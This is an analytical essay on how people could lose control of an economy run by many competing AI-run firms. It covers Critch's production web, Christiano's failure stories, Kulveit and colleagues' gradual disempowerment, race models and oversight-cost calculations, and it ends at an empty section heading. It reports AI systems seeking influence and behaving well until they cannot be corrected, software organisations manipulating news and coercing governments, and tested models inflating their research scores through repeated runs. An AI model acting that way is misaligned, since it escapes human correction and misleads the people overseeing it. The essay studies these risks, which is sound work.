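# Economies of many competing AI-run firms in which people lose control

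## What does it mean for power to be spread among AI-run firms but not held by people?

Artificial intelligence could concentrate power if one laboratory or government built systems so far ahead of everyone else's that it could impose its will on all others. Writers on AI risk call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. Some forecasters think that outcome is unlikely. They expect AI to spread through the economy roughly as electricity and computers did, into thousands of companies that keep competing. Such a world would be multipolar, meaning that several actors hold substantial power and none can overrule the rest.

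People could lose most of their power even if nobody seized all of it. Thousands of companies could divide power among themselves while AI systems made most of the decisions inside each one, and any company that slowed down to let its staff check the work would fall behind its competitors. The forecast that nobody will win outright therefore doesn't show that people will stay in charge, though many find it reassuring because they expect competition, law and elections to go on working much as they do now.

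### How many actors, and who directs them

Economists and competition authorities use the Herfindahl index to measure how widely power in a market is spread. It adds up the squares of all firms' market shares, so a monopoly scores 1 and a market of 100 equal firms scores 0.01. Because the index depends only on market shares, those 100 firms score 0.01 whether people make every decision in them or none.

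An AI-run firm is a company in which AI systems make the main operating decisions, whoever owns it. In a freight company, for example, software might choose the routes, set the prices, sign the fuel contracts and hire the drivers, while a pension fund owns the shares. Whether people direct this company depends on human oversight, which means people reviewing, approving, correcting or stopping what AI systems do. If the managers can follow the pricing decisions and reverse the bad ones, people direct the firm even though AI runs it day to day. If the managers only read a quarterly summary written by another AI system, and have never overruled anything in it, they barely direct the firm. If switching the software off would bankrupt the company within a week, the right to switch it off gives people little control.

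So both direction and the spread of power come in degrees. Treating each as a yes-or-no question loses some detail but gives four cases that are easy to tell apart.

| | People direct the actors | People do not direct the actors |
|---|---|---|
| **One actor holds power** | A government and a dominant AI company jointly control what citizens may read and say | A single AI system escapes control and overrules everyone |
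| **Many actors hold power** | Rival companies use AI models that their staff must instruct and check | Competing AI-run firms trade largely with each other, and no person can in practice correct or stop them |

Three of these cases appear in an August 2025 post on X by David Sacks, then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted it as *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks most feared "a marriage of corporate and state power", which belongs at the top left. He dismissed the lone superintelligence at the top right as a failed prediction. He saw the bottom left around him, with five American companies competing hard and models that needed a person to prompt them and verify their output. He did not discuss the bottom right, the case that most interests researchers who write about gradual disempowerment. In gradual disempowerment, people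 lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, without any seizure of power.

How bad the bottom-right case would be depends on what people keep. Under relative disempowerment, they stay well off but lose their share of influence over the economy. For example, suppose people do all the spending at first. Their spending then doubles while the whole economy grows twentyfold, mostly through AI-run firms buying from each other. People now live better than before but do only a tenth of the spending, so producers have much less reason to make what they want. Under absolute disempowerment, which is worse, people can no longer secure even their basic needs, for instance because firms with far more money outbid them for land and energy. One reason to distinguish the two is that someone could reasonably accept the first and dread the second.

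### The forecast of broad automation

The most developed economic case for expecting AI to spread widely is Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett's 2025 essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They dispute the view, which they found in essays and interviews by the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that AI will change the economy mainly by doing research and development.

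Erdil and Barnett first estimated how much research has contributed to growth so far. Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Of that, 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 points to private R&D. Erdil and Barnett added a similar amount for public research, based on a 2023 estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens, for a total of 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or roughly 20%. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing know-how account for much of the rest.

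Erdil and Barnett next compared the potential gains from automating labour in general and from automating R&D. The US economy spends about 20 times more on labour in general than on R&D labour, so a company selling automation has a much larger market outside R&D. They also compared elasticities, the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by 1%. The elasticity for labour is around 0.6, which they put at about five times the figure for R&D. On those numbers, with everything else held fixed, doubling the effective supply of labour would raise output by about 52%, and doubling R&D would raise it by about 9%. They granted that R&D may contribute more than the accounts record. But even if R&D is credited with all growth in total factor productivity, they read the standard estimates as giving it an elasticity of about 0.3, half that of labour.

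Erdil and Barnett's other main argument is that AI should take over much ordinary work before it takes over research entirely, because research requires more than the reasoning that current models do well. They went through 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that only 6 need abstract reasoning alone. Among the five most important tasks, just one does. The others involve handling samples, running equipment, or planning a study and seeing it through. An AI system able to do all of that could also do most other jobs. The evidence is fairly thin, since it rests on two people's judgement and, for a further set of research occupations, on labels from GPT-4.5. It also fits a wet laboratory better than it fits AI research, nearly all of which happens on computers.

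AI research is the difficult case for the essay's argument, because AI that improves AI might set off a feedback loop with no counterpart in medicine. Erdil and Barnett thought such a loop was about as likely as not if research needed only researchers' effort. But AI researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and clever ideas can only partly make up for a shortage of chips. Erdil and Barnett pointed to US manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital (a measure of how easily one can replace the other) is about 0.7. When this elasticity is below 1, a fixed supply of one input limits how far output can grow. If research effort and computing power combined in the same way and with equal weight, an unlimited number of AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips would raise research output at most about fivefold. Erdil and Barnett said they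 knew of no good estimate of this elasticity for AI research itself.

They concluded that the arrival of powerful AI will be "diffuse and salient", meaning that it will affect a large part of the economy and that most people will notice, because many of them will lose their jobs to it before anything more dramatic happens.

### What critics and later evidence say about the forecast

Critics of the essay mostly disputed its order of events. If the first capable AI workers are expensive to run, they will pay for themselves soonest by replacing AI researchers, who earn very high salaries. Research also suits systems that are sometimes brilliant but unreliable, because a laboratory, unlike a surgeon, can discard many bad ideas and keep a good one. AI companies know their own work best, hold the records of it, and face little regulation in automating it. Critics also objected to the essay's use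 of history. Erdil and Barnett had observed that earlier research software brought no explosion of discovery, but coding tools had only just become good when they wrote, and earlier tools had left everything else limited by human attention and working hours.

Another objection is that automating a few fields, such as chip design, cyber operations and weapons research, could add more to national power than wide deployment does, even if wide deployment adds more to national income. A state could gain a decisive lead from a sector that contributes little to measured growth. Erdil and Barnett's figures can't be used to rebut this objection, since their claim was about economic value.

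Evidence from late 2026 about the order of events is inconclusive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

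Karthik Tadepalli disputes the attribution. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45,

where labour includes the work of AI systems. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and once Tadepalli counts that extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. To some extent this is a choice about bookkeeping, since the company may have bought the compute because AI made its researchers more productive. The formula is useful for another reason. Anthropic staff using the newest internal model told METR in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Put 12 into the formula with compute held fixed, and progress should run almost four times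 as fast. METR's estimate was about half that. The poll covered only users of the latest model, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, but a gap that wide is also what one would expect if chips and experiments held research back in the way that Erdil and Barnett described.

Other measurements suggest that AI does a great deal of research work but little research on its own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In a harder test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two leading models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recently published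 human one they had never seen. One model made no improvement. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gains after an adjustment for speed, apparently by reusing older techniques. Both inflated their results by repeating nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees the METR findings as far more urgent. He writes that a naive extrapolation may leave less than a year before AI can fully improve itself. He could be right, and METR itself saw no clear bottleneck in the coming twelve months. By late 2026, AI had roughly doubled the pace of research at one leading company but was still far from taking over most ordinary jobs, which counts against the sequence Erdil and Barnett predicted. But their claim about skills concerned the complete automation of research, which nobody had achieved.

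None of these studies compares the value of AI in research with its value everywhere else, so the essay's main thesis remains largely untested. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that in mid-2025 users gained about $14 of value for every dollar that AI companies earned. Ordinary use was evidently worth a lot to people, but there is no comparable estimate for research.

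### From broad automation to safety

Suppose Erdil and Barnett are right anyway. The comforting argument then runs like this:

1. AI automates work across most of the economy, and not mainly in research.
2. Therefore no single actor gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. Therefore the outcome is safe, or at least people go on directing it.

Erdil and Barnett assert only the first step. Their essay is about where economic value will come from and how visible the change will be. It contains no claims about decisive winners, who will hold power, or safety, so refuting the third step would not refute them.

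The first step partly supports the second, because automation that takes years and happens in plain view gives rivals time to catch up and governments time to react. But one company could supply the AI that runs every firm in the country, and thousands of nominally separate firms might then act as one. Someone could also gain a narrow military lead while automation was broad everywhere else. People who believe the second step usually argue for it from a different fact, that the leading models are close in capability. Sacks made this argument in 2025. Naam made it in 2026, when he counted 14 changes at the top of the benchmark rankings in twelve months, among four companies, and estimated that freely downloadable models were about three months behind the best proprietary ones. This is decent evidence about the market for models, but it would weaken quickly if one company's research began to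 accelerate and its rivals' did not.

Sacks also takes the third step. *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (Axios, 2025) reported that he called the situation "Goldilocks" and the spread of capability good news. He quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expects "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" in place of one dominant machine. Such a balance leaves people in charge if the humans in each fusion direct the AI. If they merely own the shares or sign the forms, power may stay just as balanced among the fusions without people holding it.

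The third step therefore also needs the premise that the many actors answer to people. The bottom-right case shows that the conclusion does not follow without it. In that case, AI systems run all of the 100 equal firms, and nobody can correct or stop any of them. The first two steps hold completely, because automation is as broad as it could be and no firm can overrule the others, but people direct nothing.

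Sacks did supply the premise, as an observation about the models of the day. In the post that Marginal Revolution reprinted, he wrote that they were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function" and needed heavy prompting and repeated checking to produce anything of business value. On this account, people stay in charge because the machines cannot manage without them. He added that the race was dynamic and things could change. OpenAI's agents now finish nearly half of those two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, so the need for constant prompting has clearly shrunk. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* reported in November 2026 that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

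Models still need checking, as the inflated results that Owen and Bye caught show. But a company can skip the review, accept the occasional bad result and come out ahead on speed, so the premise cannot rest for long on what AI systems are unable to do. It would have to rest on something that makes firms answer to people even when they could run without them: owners who insist on it, AI that does what its owner wants, or laws that governments can still enforce. Spreading power more widely does not obviously help with any of these. Naam is glad that a plural world is coming and much prefers it to domination by any one person, company or nation, but also remarks that decentralisation makes AI hard to control, "for good or ill". Close rivals and downloadable models stop a single company from dictating terms to everyone, but they also mean that a government that wants to correct a mistake must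 do so in thousands of places.

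## How could people lose direction of the economy if no one takes over?

In one influential story, companies gradually stop needing people. The AI researcher Andrew Critch told it in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) and called the group of companies the production web. In its main versions, each firm makes changes that look profitable at the time, and together these changes produce an economy that people can't direct or stop, even though no company plans to take over and no AI system rebels.

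### The production web

The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Rival software companies use it to build management assistants, which analyse a company's cash flows, workflows and messages to recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff and settle disputes between colleagues without them. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, including some chief executives.

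Companies that hold back begin to fall behind and come under pressure to adopt the software too. The most automated companies are also good trading partners for one another, because they respond quickly, handle many negotiations at once and come up with more inventive deals. Automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities form a small economy with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually these firms can run without supplies from outside the group. One of them develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years most of the firms have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

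At this stage, customers benefit from plentiful, very cheap goods. But human-run banks are too slow for the firms, so they move to purely digital currencies, and regulators who audit them can no longer trace the money. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. Each company roughly aims to maximize production in its sector, but its exact goal is encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters that developers tuned years earlier to get good business results. The courts offer little help because competition law focuses mainly on harm to consumers, and these consumers are getting low prices.

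By the time everyone agrees that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, the firms have well-defended facilities everywhere, and people depend on those facilities for basic needs. The firms no longer have to keep people content, so less and less of their output benefits anyone. Eventually they use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't, and humanity dies out.

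### The same ending by other routes

Critch told the story four times. In the second version, coding assistants first replace engineers and even some chief technology officers. Companies then use them to write negotiating software and later an automated manager. In the third, some banks keep pace by automating themselves, and regulators demand regular reports on what the firms spend, why, and how society will benefit. Some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find this would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

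The fourth version takes less than two years. A company gives away bargaining software to promote its new digital currency, and developers use it to set up decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which make deals and hold money through software without any managers. Five DAOs exist after 30 days. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company, partly because some run anonymous news sites and leak true information that makes companies more willing to deal. By the end of the first year one DAO is building 100,000 free houses a day, and nearly everyone is delighted. In the second year, three DAOs start covering the planet with factories that build more factories. This version is a poor example of a world in which no one takes over, because the DAOs plainly seize power, even though several organisations share it at the end. The DAOs manipulate the news, and armed drones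 visit some heads of state to pressure them to give up their nuclear weapons.

Critch used these variants to explain a process he called robust and agent-agnostic, meaning that it tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others carry on and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different moments. In the production web, competition pushes firms toward the same result, because a firm that keeps its managers loses business to one that doesn't. The outcome is therefore much the same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether banks automate themselves or lose their customers to automated rivals.

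If this is right, correcting one AI system or closing one company would achieve little, because another would take its place. Critch thought it was arguably necessary both to give all the agents involved strong preferences against pushing people aside and to make competition less intense and dealings between firms more cooperative. He did not think all such processes were harmful, and he endorsed a proposal to have regulators compete in a market to find the best ways of controlling AI risks.

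A shorter example in the same post illustrates why adding people to a process does little good if they can act only on the machine's reports. Two countries deter each other with AI systems that watch for attacks. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In the other, people make the final decision, but they have instructions to retaliate whenever an attack appears to be under way, so a false alarm leads to the same war.

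The variants are limited evidence of robustness. Critch changed who takes each step and how quickly, but in every version he kept the competitive pressure and the assumption that governments can't keep up. He wrote that it does not matter how or when they fall behind, "only that they fall behind eventually". A harder test would include a version in which customers refuse to buy from unsupervised firms, or in which a regulator can still cut off their electricity. One reviewer similarly objected that the stories assume much of the economy always makes the most efficient change, although large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers sometimes revolt. How much business a firm loses by keeping people involved depends on costs and market conditions that the stories leave out.

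### Two earlier accounts

Critch credited the idea of a self-contained network of companies to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Alexander starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the human race, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. Alexander then imagines software and robots replacing the inventor, the workers and the chief executive, each time because it raises profits. An automated investment fund owns the company, which now sells batteries only for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. The company may still grow, but it no longer has anything to do with what any person wants.

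Alexander also gave reasons to doubt his own idea, and they apply to the production web too. The first companies must sell to people, because there are no other customers. Later companies can sell to those companies, and so on, but each firm's business should still trace back to some human demand. Likewise, funds can own other funds, but the last owner in the chain should be a person. An economy with no human purpose would therefore have to arise by accident. He imagined a steelmaker that takes payment in mining robots and a robot maker that takes payment in steel. The two could keep expanding forever without another customer, but he did not claim to know whether a whole economy could work that way.

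Alexander also considered a long supply chain in which each company serves the next slightly badly. If each of 100 companies preserved 99% of what the one before it wanted, only about 37% would survive to the end. But a battery maker that receives the wrong steel will find another supplier, so the errors need not multiply as long as people at the end of the chain still have money and notice what they are getting. Alexander didn't expect this future, because he thought superintelligent AI would probably burst out of a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

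Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a different cause in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods. A police force can use it to reduce reported crime, but reports also fall when victims are too frightened or discouraged to make them. Christiano expected machine learning to widen such gaps between what is measured and what people want throughout society. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors would own increasingly valuable shares while their advisers misled them about what the money was achieving. People would notice and fix these problems for a while, but eventually the system would become too complex for people to work out how to fix.

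In the second half of Christiano's essay, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. They behave well as long as doing so gains them influence, and stop once people could not recover from a correlated failure, in which many systems go wrong at once. Both halves assume that intent alignment has failed, meaning that the systems are not really trying to do what the people they work for want. Critch put competition at the centre instead, and Christiano objected to this change of emphasis.

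One reader of Christiano's essay commented that such stories can give the impression that no robot army ever seizes control, when any army worth having by then would be made up of robots. Christiano agreed that armies mattered in the essay's second half. In the first half, he thought the decisive loss would come earlier, when people could no longer understand or correct what was happening, and that machines might take over within a year or so after that. On this view, gradual disempowerment could prepare the way for a seizure of power. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said people might be unable to undo the handover because almost everyone doing anything in the world by then would be an AI system, and those systems would not want to go back.

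### Why markets serve people now

Critch's story says little about why companies serve people in the first place. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that markets mostly produce what people want because firms need people as workers and customers, although markets will also supply harmful things if someone pays for them. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, a share that has stayed fairly steady for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. These percentages can't be added together because the first is a share of income and the second is a share of spending in the same economy.

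Someone who buys a coffee relies on farmers, shippers and baristas who mostly want to earn a living. These workers can buy coffee themselves because somebody needs their work. They can also influence the economy deliberately by going on strike, boycotting a company or refusing to work in an industry they dislike. Kulveit and colleagues thought these deliberate acts mattered less than the combined effect of everyone's ordinary work and shopping, which is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

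Earlier machines did not end the economy's need for human workers. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate, so people moved into other kinds of work. AI that could do both the task and the deciding might leave them no other work to move into. A harmful industry could then operate even if no person would work for it, strikes would cost employers little, and wages would no longer pay for most consumption. Companies would also let AI choose their investments and suppliers, and shoppers would increasingly buy what it recommended.

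The argument is stronger for labour than for consumption. If AI can do nearly all work more cheaply, wages will probably shrink as a share of national income, unless customers insist on having many things done by a person. But people could still receive money as shareholders or from the government. Consumer spending already exceeds labour income by about 10 points of GDP, so at least a seventh of that spending must come from profits, rent, interest or borrowing. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that people's spending power would fall "without unprecedented changes in redistribution", and much of their case depends on that condition.

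They listed four incentives for businesses to adopt AI:

- Companies that keep strict human oversight would lose ground to companies that let AI make faster and better decisions about investments, supplies and resources.
- A human expert needs years of training, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it around the clock.
- Employers of people must deal with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, and few comparable costs apply to AI.
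- People and firms invest less in skills that they expect AI to take over, which speeds up the replacement before AI can fully do the work.

Only the incentive about competition directly concerns who makes decisions. The other three explain why a firm would replace its workers, which it could do while a few people stayed in charge. The point about costs is somewhat overstated. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that AI systems operated "in a regulatory vacuum", but the European Union and China already had binding AI rules. Still, those rules do not add to the cost of AI labour the way a payroll tax adds to the cost of a worker. The incentive about skills may also matter for oversight, because if fewer young people train as accountants or engineers, fewer will be able to check the AI that does that work.

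### From lost influence to lost subsistence

The path from useful software to human ruin has about seven steps. Critch and Kulveit and colleagues give arguments for the early steps, though some are incomplete, and mostly describe the late ones without arguing for them.

| Step | Reason given | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Firms hand decisions to AI | AI is faster and easier to copy | How much a firm loses by keeping people involved |
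| Firms that hold back shrink | More automated rivals outperform them | How long large or protected firms can hold out |
| Automated firms trade mainly with each other | They close deals faster | Why they would neglect people who still have money |
| Banks and regulators lose track | Firms stop using human-run banks, and countries loosen rules to attract business | Whether every country would do so, and why regulators could not read the public payment records that many digital currencies keep |
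| People's share of spending falls | Wages shrink | How much people receive from shares and governments |
| People can no longer stop the firms | They depend on the firms, whose sites are well defended | Who built the defences, and why governments allowed it |
| People cannot meet their basic needs | Firms outbid them or exhaust what they need | How far prices, incomes and damage would go |

The last step has the most serious consequences and the least support. Kulveit and colleagues described two ways it could happen. AI-run firms might make more profitable use of land, energy and raw materials than people do, and bid up prices until people could not afford necessities. Or producers might stop maintaining the supply chains that people rely on, much as a bus company drops a route with few passengers. Entertainment could remain cheap and plentiful in either case. They also mentioned that markets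 might become too fast and complicated for people to take part in, which would further reduce people's influence but would not by itself leave anyone hungry.

The bidding argument requires the price of necessities to rise much faster than people's incomes. Suppose a household earns $100 a day and spends $40 of it on food, housing and energy. If its income doubles while the price of these necessities triples, it spends $120 out of $200 and has $80 left, more than the $60 it had before. If the price rises sixfold instead, the necessities cost $240 and the household can't afford them. So people don't lose their subsistence in this way just because their share of the economy shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues did not estimate how fast prices or incomes would rise.

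The danger would also vary from person to person. Someone who owns a home and some farmland has little to fear from rising land prices as long as the law protects their title, but a tenant with no shares could be in trouble early. In 2018, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, cited by Kulveit and colleagues, considered whether competition from AI might make necessities unaffordable and leave people too weak to defend their property. The second condition matters because owners who could defend their property could refuse to sell it.

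In Critch's ending, industry instead exhausts or ruins farmland, water and air, which would kill people however much money they had. But governments would first have to lose the ability to enforce ordinary environmental law. The ending therefore depends on the earlier claim that nobody can stop the firms, which Critch also mostly narrates rather than argues for.

He later gave a substantially different reason for expecting the worst. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he wrote that he expected automated industry to cause human extinction because an increasingly powerful fraction of people would be "okay with that". This argument requires influential people to accept the outcome, whereas in the original story nobody has to want it. Kulveit and colleagues quote his personal estimate of the chance of a gradual handover that ends in extinction as 50%,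 but the figures in another copy of the post imply 55%. A commenter doubted the mechanism, arguing that technology advanced enough for such an economy would probably kill everyone sooner, through deliberate or accidental use.

Critch proposed strengthening industries that specifically care for people, such as medicine, so that some businesses would keep a commercial interest in human survival. In effect, he wants to preserve some of the dependence on human customers that Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken.

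### What the gradual accounts leave out

All these accounts assume that people fail to prevent the outcome. Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks they assume this too easily. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that feedback only ever makes matters worse in the work of Kulveit and colleagues and in a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In both, people mostly look on while AI displaces them, although real people have often fought back against disruptive technology. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, campaigners have gone on hunger strike against AI development, and American screenwriters have demanded protection from AI in their contracts.

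Jedlička also expected countries to diverge, so he thought it unlikely that people everywhere would lose power in the same way. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, the Communist Party tightly controls China's economy, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures. He used the term "social singularity" for the point at which people react so strongly to the expected arrival of powerful AI that they redirect its development, possibly before such AI exists.

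The complaint that these scenarios leave out resistance is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues discussed taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight and limits on what AI may own, and explained why firms and countries would have reasons to evade them. In Critch's third version, regulators demand reports and citizens call for a shutdown. Christiano expected populist pushes for reform, and thought some states might "really put on the brakes" and then fall behind. These writers include opposition, but it loses in their scenarios, and they say little about what would allow it to win. Jedlička is right about that gap. It seriously weakens Critch's claim that the outcome is robust, though the individual pressures on firms remain.

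A country that restrains its AI-run firms can grow more slowly than its neighbours and still govern itself, unless the gap becomes so wide that others can coerce it or outbid it for what it needs. The usual objection to restraint is that the country will fall behind, but nobody in this debate has estimated how wide the gap would be.

Several of Jedlička's other mechanisms could just as easily hasten the loss of control. He stresses that early choices about technology can become very hard to reverse, and a decision to let AI run the banks could be one of them. He expects some people to grow attached to AI companions or to depend on AI companies for their income, and imagines them forming a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who defend the new order. He grants that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also allows that events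 might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt, and he does not estimate how likely a revolt is to succeed.

Jedlička's historical examples also come from economies that still needed human labour. Screenwriters can hurt a studio by striking because it has no good substitute for them. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be well placed to organise. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's leverage comes from, a strike will achieve far less once AI can do the strikers' work. Firms that have grown rich by then can also lobby against new restrictions. Resistance would therefore have to come early, while goods were getting cheaper and most people had little to complain about.

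## When does competition reward a firm for cutting human oversight?

How much business a firm in Critch's production web would lose by keeping people involved depends on what review costs, how long it takes, who pays for the mistakes a reviewer would have caught, and how readily customers switch to a cheaper or faster rival. Three small calculations with invented numbers show how these factors combine.

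### Illustration 1: who pays for mistakes

A company repairs boilers and uses AI to sign off each job from photographs and sensor readings. Once in 1,000 jobs, the system passes a faulty repair that causes $20,000 of damage. An engineer who looked over every job would catch the fault, at a cost of $5 a job. Across all jobs, that review prevents an average loss of $20. The company gains from keeping it only if

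cost of review < expected loss prevented × share of that loss the company bears.

A company that bears the whole loss keeps the engineer, because each $5 review prevents $20 of losses. But if tenants, neighbours and their insurers absorb 80% of the damage, the review saves the company only $4, so the company gains $1 a job by dropping it. Everyone else loses $16, which leaves society $15 worse off overall. The company gains by dropping the review whenever its share of the loss is below 25%. If the engineer caught only half the faults, that threshold would be 50%.

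Competition is only part of the reason to drop the review in this example, since a monopolist would also save $1 by doing so. But a monopolist whose owner dislikes the idea can keep the engineer and accept slightly lower profits, while a company with thin margins that keeps its engineer may lose customers to a rival that drops the review and cuts its price by $1.

### Illustration 2: the cost of waiting

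Suppose a law firm takes ten hours to produce a contract, nine for drafting and one for a partner's review. If AI drafts 100 times faster, drafting takes 5.4 minutes. The whole job then takes 65.4 minutes with the review, about 9 times faster than before, or 5.4 minutes without it, about 111 times faster.

| Speed-up in drafting | Time with review | Time without review | How many times longer with review |
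|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 114 minutes | 54 minutes | 2 |
| 100 times | 65 minutes | 5.4 minutes | 12 |
| 1,000 times | 61 minutes | 32 seconds | 112 |

The partner works at the same pace in every row, but the relative delay grows as the AI improves. A firm that keeps the hour of review can never work more than ten times faster than it did originally, however fast the drafting becomes.

An hour's delay for human review matters only to customers who are in a hurry. A home buyer who must wait two weeks for a mortgage gains little from receiving the contract an hour sooner, but a trading firm could lose a deal in that hour. A firm can hire more partners to review more contracts a day, though each customer still waits an hour. Where mistakes are easy to reverse, the firm can send the work out immediately and check it afterwards.

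### Illustration 3: how quickly the market shifts

Suppose firms without review grow faster than firms with review by a constant rate *g* a year. The ratio of their market shares then grows exponentially at that rate. For the firms without review to go from 10% of the market to 90%, the ratio must rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. Since the natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, this takes 4.39/*g* years, which is 88 years if *g* is 0.05 and 15 years if *g* is 0.30.

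Saving a dollar on a $200 boiler repair would probably produce a very small *g*. Finishing twelve times sooner could produce a large one, at least where customers care about speed. Laws, owners and technology would all change many times over 88 years, so a weak advantage is little help in predicting where an industry will end up, but 15 years is short enough to worry about.

Practices can spread through imitation as well as through market selection, in which firms with profitable practices outgrow the rest. Managers at a supervised firm may see a rival's profits and cancel their own reviews at the next budget meeting. Imitation could change an industry much faster than the formula suggests.

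Accidents reduce the advantage of cutting oversight. If unsupervised firms grow faster by 0.05 a year but accidents destroy about 5% of them annually, their market share stops rising. Accidents limit their share less if the firms all use the same model and fail together about once in twenty years. Starting from 10% of the market, they would reach 23% by the twentieth year with a growth advantage of 0.05, and 98% with an advantage of 0.30. In the second case, hardly any supervised firms would remain to take over the work when the unsupervised firms failed.

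### Races with a single winner

A race to develop a powerful new technology may reward only the winner, which gives competitors a stronger reason to cut corners than they have in an ordinary market, where many sellers can survive. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of such a race in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model as having several competitors, each with a given capability. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Because safety slows development, each competitor can improve its chance of winning by being less careful, which gives its rivals reason to do the same.

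How much safety a leading competitor can keep depends partly on its margin over its rivals. Suppose a competitor's speed is its capability minus its safety, the leader has a capability of 3.0 and its only rival 2.7, and each regards the other's victory as no better than a disaster. The rival will then give up all its safety to win, so the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.3 if it wants to stay ahead. That leaves a 70% chance of disaster. But if each side gets half as much from the other's safe victory as from its own, the rival is no longer willing to give up all its safety to win. The leader can then raise its safety to 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. A windfall clause, under which the winner promises to share extraordinary profits, could help in this way by giving the losers a stake in a safe outcome.

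This model fits a contest between AI laboratories better than it fits boiler repair, because it has one prize and one possible disaster that harms everybody. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race of many steps, in which a team that skips precautions moves faster but risks a setback that harms only that team. The risk rises with the number of steps at which the team skips precautions. This is closer to the position of a company that bears its own losses, which will be careful out of self-interest if the risk is large enough.

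Later models suggest that more competition does not always mean less safety. According to the literature review in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed, which supports the worry about a multipolar world. But Fudenberg and Koh found that two firms facing a shared danger race indefinitely when the risk is low and do not race when it is high, and that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. Competitors may therefore hold back from an obvious catastrophe but tolerate a long series of smaller risks, which is roughly how people lose control in the gradual accounts.

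Some evidence suggests that people respond to a race as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competing against an opponent chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to the opponent's previous choice, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Attitudes to risk alone could not explain this pattern. However, the participants were playing a simplified game, whereas a company's board also has to consider lawyers, insurers and the company's reputation.

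### Selection among the AI systems themselves

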